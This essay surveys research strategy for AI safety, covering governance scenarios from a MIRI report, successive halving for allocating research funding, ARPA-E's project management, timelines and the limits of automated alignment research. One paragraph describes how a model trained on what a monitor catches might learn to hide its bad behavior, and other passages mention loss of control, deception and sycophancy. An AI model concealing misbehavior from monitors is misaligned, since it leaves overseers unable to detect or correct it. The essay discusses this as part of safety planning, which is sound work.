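Dickens calls *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) the broadest published plan. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, describe four ways governments could respond to advanced AI and rate each on four risks: people losing control of AI, someone misusing it, war between major powers, and the world getting stuck with bad values or a permanent dictatorship.

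| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and later use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies make most decisions, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
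| Threat of Sabotage | Countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and MIRI already favored a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the world in April 2026 as closest to Light-Touch, which the institute considers much too dangerous. The report is still useful to people who reject its ratings, because it lists about 400 research questions across the four scenarios. These include how the people in charge of the national project could recognize that their strategy had become too dangerous, and what might help rivals in the sabotage scenario move to a verified agreement.

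Only one of the four scenarios can occur, so the formula for three separate plans doesn't apply here. Suppose one scenario has a 40% chance of occurring, and a plan that works only in that scenario has a 60% chance of success there. The plan's overall chance of success is 24%. Adding weaker plans for the other scenarios, each with a 20% chance of success in its own scenario, raises the total to 36%. Preparing for several futures can therefore be worthwhile even if the extra plans are weak, as long as they don't take too much from the main one.

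Barnett and Scher still put most of their effort into Off Switch and Halt. Their MIRI team has also drafted a treaty for it, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Dickens reads Barnett and Scher's report as implying that this path depends on the fewest conditions. He acknowledges in a footnote that what matters is the chance that all of a path's conditions hold, so a path with few conditions can still be unlikely to work. Two independent conditions at 50% each have a 25% chance of both holding, compared with about 43% for eight conditions at 90% each. Agreement between rival governments could easily be one of the less likely conditions.

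### When one plan undermines another

Some paths also conflict. A national project needs tight security to keep secrets from other countries. The sabotage scenario needs security weak enough for rivals to watch each other's progress and interfere with it, but strong enough to keep out terrorists. A government can't fully prepare for both. Waiting can also make a path less viable. MIRI considers control of specialized chips a promising way to enforce a halt because few suppliers make them, but expects this to become much less promising if the supply chain expands.

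The same problem arises inside Google's plan, which has two lines of defense. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if they fail. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained on whatever the monitor catches might learn to hide its bad behavior instead of giving it up, in which case the first line of defense would have disabled the second. They also recommend keeping the people who attack a system's protections separate from those who build them, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same weakness.

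Reducing one AI risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. In the meantime, they recommend combining alignment with robustness, AI control and, especially, good governance.

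A commenter on Dickens's essay suggests looking for measures that don't interfere with anything else, such as publishing stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that models trained on them will do the same. The commenter doubted that this would have much effect but thought it could be very cheap, and knew of only one person with a grant to try it, $5,000 for AI-written science fiction. If ten such measures each had an independent 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would work, though 3% may be too high for science fiction.

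## When should a field move from surveying to committing?

A field may be able to keep ten measures going at once if each needs few resources, but it can't pursue ten resource-intensive research directions for long. At some point it has to put most of its people on a few of those directions. In the model of Moreno-Bote and colleagues, the best schedule started broad and narrowed in waves. Successive halving is a simple rule for deciding how fast to narrow.

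### Halve the list and double the budget

*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies successive halving, a rule Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013, to tuning machine-learning systems. An engineer may have dozens of possible settings for a system, and training it fully with each one takes too long. Under successive halving, the engineer trains the system briefly with each setting, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. Every round gets the same share of the budget, so each surviving setting gets twice as much as in the round before. In the paper's experiments, this typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods.

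A funder with 100 researcher-years and 16 research directions could do the same:

| Stage | Directions | Researcher-years each | Cost of stage | Total so far for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 14 |

The plan uses 96 researcher-years and leaves four for reviewing the results. Splitting the 96 evenly would give each direction six, while this plan gives the last four directions 14 each. The full procedure would continue until one direction was left, but a safety field has reason to stop at four because it can benefit from more than one success.

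### What an early cut can miss

Jamieson and Talwalkar assume that each candidate's results eventually settle at a final value, but that nobody knows how quickly. They show that an interim comparison of two candidates is sure to be right once each result is off by less than half the gap between their final values. Suppose two research directions would eventually score 80 and 60. If both interim scores are less than 10 points off, the better direction must score above 70 and the worse one below 70. If the errors can be larger, a funder may drop the better direction. Since the funder doesn't know how fast the errors shrink, they can never be certain from a poor interim score that a direction isn't the best.

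Each cut adds to the risk of dropping the best direction. If that direction has an 80% chance of surviving the first cut and a 90% chance of surviving the second, it has a 72% chance of reaching the last stage.

Slow directions do much worse. A direction that shows nothing until it has had ten researcher-years will look like a failure at both cuts, which come after two and six researcher-years, even though the third stage would have revealed its value. If all 16 directions are like this, both cuts are random, and the best direction has only a 25% chance of reaching the last stage. The funder would do better to pick ten directions at random and give each ten researcher-years, which would include the best one 62.5% of the time.

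If only one direction is slow and the funder knows which, protecting it takes a small share of the budget. The funder can divide 100 researcher-years by setting aside ten for the slow direction, then giving two each to the other 15, four more each to the best seven, and eight more each to the best four. But any team with poor results can say it needs more time. A funder could ask a team that wants protection to name something observable that should exist after two years, even if it isn't a result. The seL4 team, for example, could always report how much of its proof was left.

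When to make the first cut also depends on how long experiments take. DeepMind's interpretability team can give a new direction two weeks because many of its experiments are quick. *Hyperband* (2016) presents an algorithm for people who don't know how long to wait. It runs successive halving several times, starting some runs with many candidates on short trials and others with a few candidates on long trials. A funder could similarly run one program of many short grants and another of a few long ones.

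### Signs that it is time to commit

A field has good reason to commit when it has a measure that tracks its real goal. One test is whether work that improves the measure also improves other measures that nobody was trying to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes such a test. In the experiment, AI agents retrained small language models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behavior, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

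A field with a single popular benchmark should be slow to commit to whatever scores best on it. When agents optimized only one benchmark, their gains did not generalize. When their overall score was the geometric mean of their progress on several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten behaviors also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Under this scoring, a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

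Judging by the history of computer security, another sign is that one class of failure dominates, as memory errors did at Microsoft and in Chrome. Reusable tools, such as those from the seL4 project, are a third reason to commit, because they reduce the effort later work takes.

A field should go back to surveying when important surprises keep coming from outside its agenda. The move to networks surprised the builders of secure kernels, and language models surprised the researchers who designed penalties for side effects. A field should also do so when work on an agenda improves only the agenda's own metric, as happened with reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders.

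These signs come from a few histories and are easier to recognize in hindsight. Nobody seems to have tested how often they would have led a field to commit too early or give up too soon.

### How funders stop projects

Some public funders already make decisions in stages. DARPA has long asked applicants a set of questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, including which midterm and final "exams" would show that the project is working. Applicants therefore have to choose the tests before anyone knows the results.

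ARPA-E, which funds energy research on the DARPA model, gives its program directors unusual power over projects. According to the National Academies, the directors serve renewable three-year terms and have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fall short of expectations. Staff review milestones and work plans every quarter, ExecutiveGov reports. They can also change a running project's milestones, budget and timeline.

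Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, examined ARPA-E's internal data to see how staff used these powers. Staff often modified projects, usually by changing the timeline, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. ARPA-E therefore resembles successive halving in cutting weak projects, but is less inclined to reward strong ones.

Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. Staff may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted good ones. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make research funding more productive when the funder is also willing to take large risks at the start. This makes sense because a funder who can stop a project early loses less by trying it.

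But the Howard Hughes Medical Institute seemed to get more top papers by tolerating early failure. ARPA-E funds projects, while the institute funds people and lets them change direction, so the two policies conflict less than they seem to. A young safety field could borrow from both by ending failing projects and keeping the researchers on to try something else. Otherwise, people whose jobs depend on a project have an incentive to insist that it only needs more time.

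ARPA-E has not shown that its approach would work everywhere. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the model suits research with a defined mission, on technologies still in the slow early part of an S-curve, before progress speeds up. Energy researchers can also measure a battery's output. ARIA had no agreed measure of safety, and could cancel its £18 million track only because the reasons were so clear.

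ARPA-E also keeps surveying after it commits. Alongside its focused programs, it holds an open call every three years. An agency official told ExecutiveGov that this helps it find areas it "had no idea existed." A safety field could use a similar call to look for surprises without waiting for its main agenda to fail.

### Should newcomers survey or specialize?

The advice to survey first assumes that a researcher can recognize a promising direction from a brief look, which newcomers often can't do. Some people in AI safety therefore argue that a newcomer should pick a direction almost at random, pursue it in depth, and survey the field only after developing some judgment. If many newcomers do this, the field will still explore many directions. For example, if 20 newcomers each pick one of ten directions at random, they will cover about nine on average. If they all take the same introductory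 course and copy the teacher's favorite, they may cover only one or two.

Research on design gives this argument some support. Nigel Cross's 2004 review *Expertise in design* reports that novices tend to work out one part of a solution in depth before turning to the next, while experts more often survey the whole problem first, though they also go deep on parts that look difficult. These findings don't show that novices learn faster by working this way. Designers also find out fairly soon whether a design works, whereas a newcomer who spends two years on an AI safety problem may get little feedback and learn little about which problems are promising.

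Judgment about where to start seems to matter less when trials are quick. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs of their AI agents a starting idea from an experienced safety researcher and let 30 other runs choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Each trial took about half an hour of training, so an agent that began with a poor idea could soon replace it. A person whose trial takes two years can't recover as easily, so expert advice on where to begin matters more.

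### How much time is left?

Deadlines complicate staged commitment because a late stage is useless if nobody has time to finish it. In November 2026, people drew opposite conclusions about how much time remained. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted an investigation by METR, the evaluation group where she works, as showing that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

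Forecasters often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of this measure from METR's tests with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is good evidence against treating test results as a forecast of ordinary work, but it doesn't show how much time remains, so a field has to plan both for having little time and for having a lot.

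Suppose ten teams can each work on a quick approach that takes three years or a slow one that takes eight. Each approach has a 60% chance of resting on correct assumptions, and if it does, each team working on it has a 20% chance of success. The field certainly has three years but may not have eight. The chance that at least one team succeeds in time depends on how the field divides its teams:

| Teams on quick and slow approaches | 10% chance of having eight years | 50% chance | 90% chance |
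|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 7 and 3 | 49% | 55% | 61% |
| 5 and 5 | 43% | 52% | 62% |
| 0 and 10 | 5% | 27% | 48% |

The field should put every team on work that can finish sooner unless the chance of having eight years is above about 28%. At 50%, assigning a few teams to the slow approach is slightly better than assigning none, and at 90%, the field should split its teams about evenly between the two.

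A short deadline justifies dropping slow work, but not betting on a single quick approach. Suppose there are two quick approaches, each with the same odds as before. With time for only one round of work, putting all ten teams on one approach gives a 54% chance of success, while splitting them evenly gives 64%. With time for two rounds, all ten teams could try one approach and then the other, for a 78% chance. More time therefore makes it safer to concentrate on one approach at a time, because the field can recover from a bad choice.

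The main exception is work that needs a minimum effort, which may leave the field with enough teams for only one approach.

### More trials than anyone can judge

AI agents could make surveys much cheaper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that three agents wrote 117 papers for about $9 each, compared with about $1,040 each for another automated system. If research trials in general became 100 times cheaper, a field following the square-root rule would try ten times as many directions and run ten times as many trials of each.

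But a trial is useful only if somebody can judge the result. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make progress in several areas of theory and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers expected to take months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In work like this, capacity is limited by how many results people can review, so adding more agents helps little.

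Successive halving helps because it requires few reviews. With 16 directions, the funder reviews 16 after the first stage, eight after the second and four after the third, for a total of 28 reviews. Jamieson and Talwalkar chose it partly for this reason, since evaluating a candidate can take far more computation than training it a little longer. Proof checkers also help with mathematical questions, but most safety questions aren't mathematical.

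Agents are also much better at research when a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite a test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied. The researchers behind the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and complained of poorly motivated experiments and no novel contribution. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

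In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added open-ended tasks to its own tests, including one to design a new test of AI abilities. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

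### The pull of measurable problems

These differences could strengthen the streetlight effect. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. On all seven problems where people also submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 researchers each had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts. But progress on problems with good benchmarks is still becoming very cheap, while work on problems without benchmarks costs about as much as before. Funders who want visible results will be more tempted to choose the measurable problems.

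There is some evidence that AI already narrows research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. One likely reason is that AI tools work best in areas with plenty of data (Chemistry World, *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress*).

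The individual gains may partly reflect which scientists take up AI. The papers also cover about 40 years, so most predate AI agents and involve narrower tools. But agents seem to narrow research too. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that ideas from AI agents were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same areas. Using several different models closed only about a third of that gap.

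Chen and colleagues' agents converged much more strongly. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that was already prominent in the literature. This did not obviously hurt their scores, since agents that explored more widely did no better. Requiring novelty led to a method against power seeking that did much better in a separate behavioral audit, but a method against sycophancy that did worse. Convergence is a bigger problem if the popular approach has a hidden flaw, because then nearly every solution shares it.

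The opposite outcome is also possible. If agents can deal with the measurable problems in hours, those problems may soon need few people, and the rest could work on problems that nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues describe a similar division of labor, in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. They point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Making such failures measurable would become the most valuable human contribution, especially while models remain poor at designing tests.

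Whether this happens depends on what funders do with the people they free up, and they can't rely on agents to tell them whether the field has become too narrow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, class that question among the tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, so training agents on human approval won't reliably teach them to answer it. Extra agents may not supply independent opinions either, because they often share training data and even weights. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a gap in the field's research, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot.
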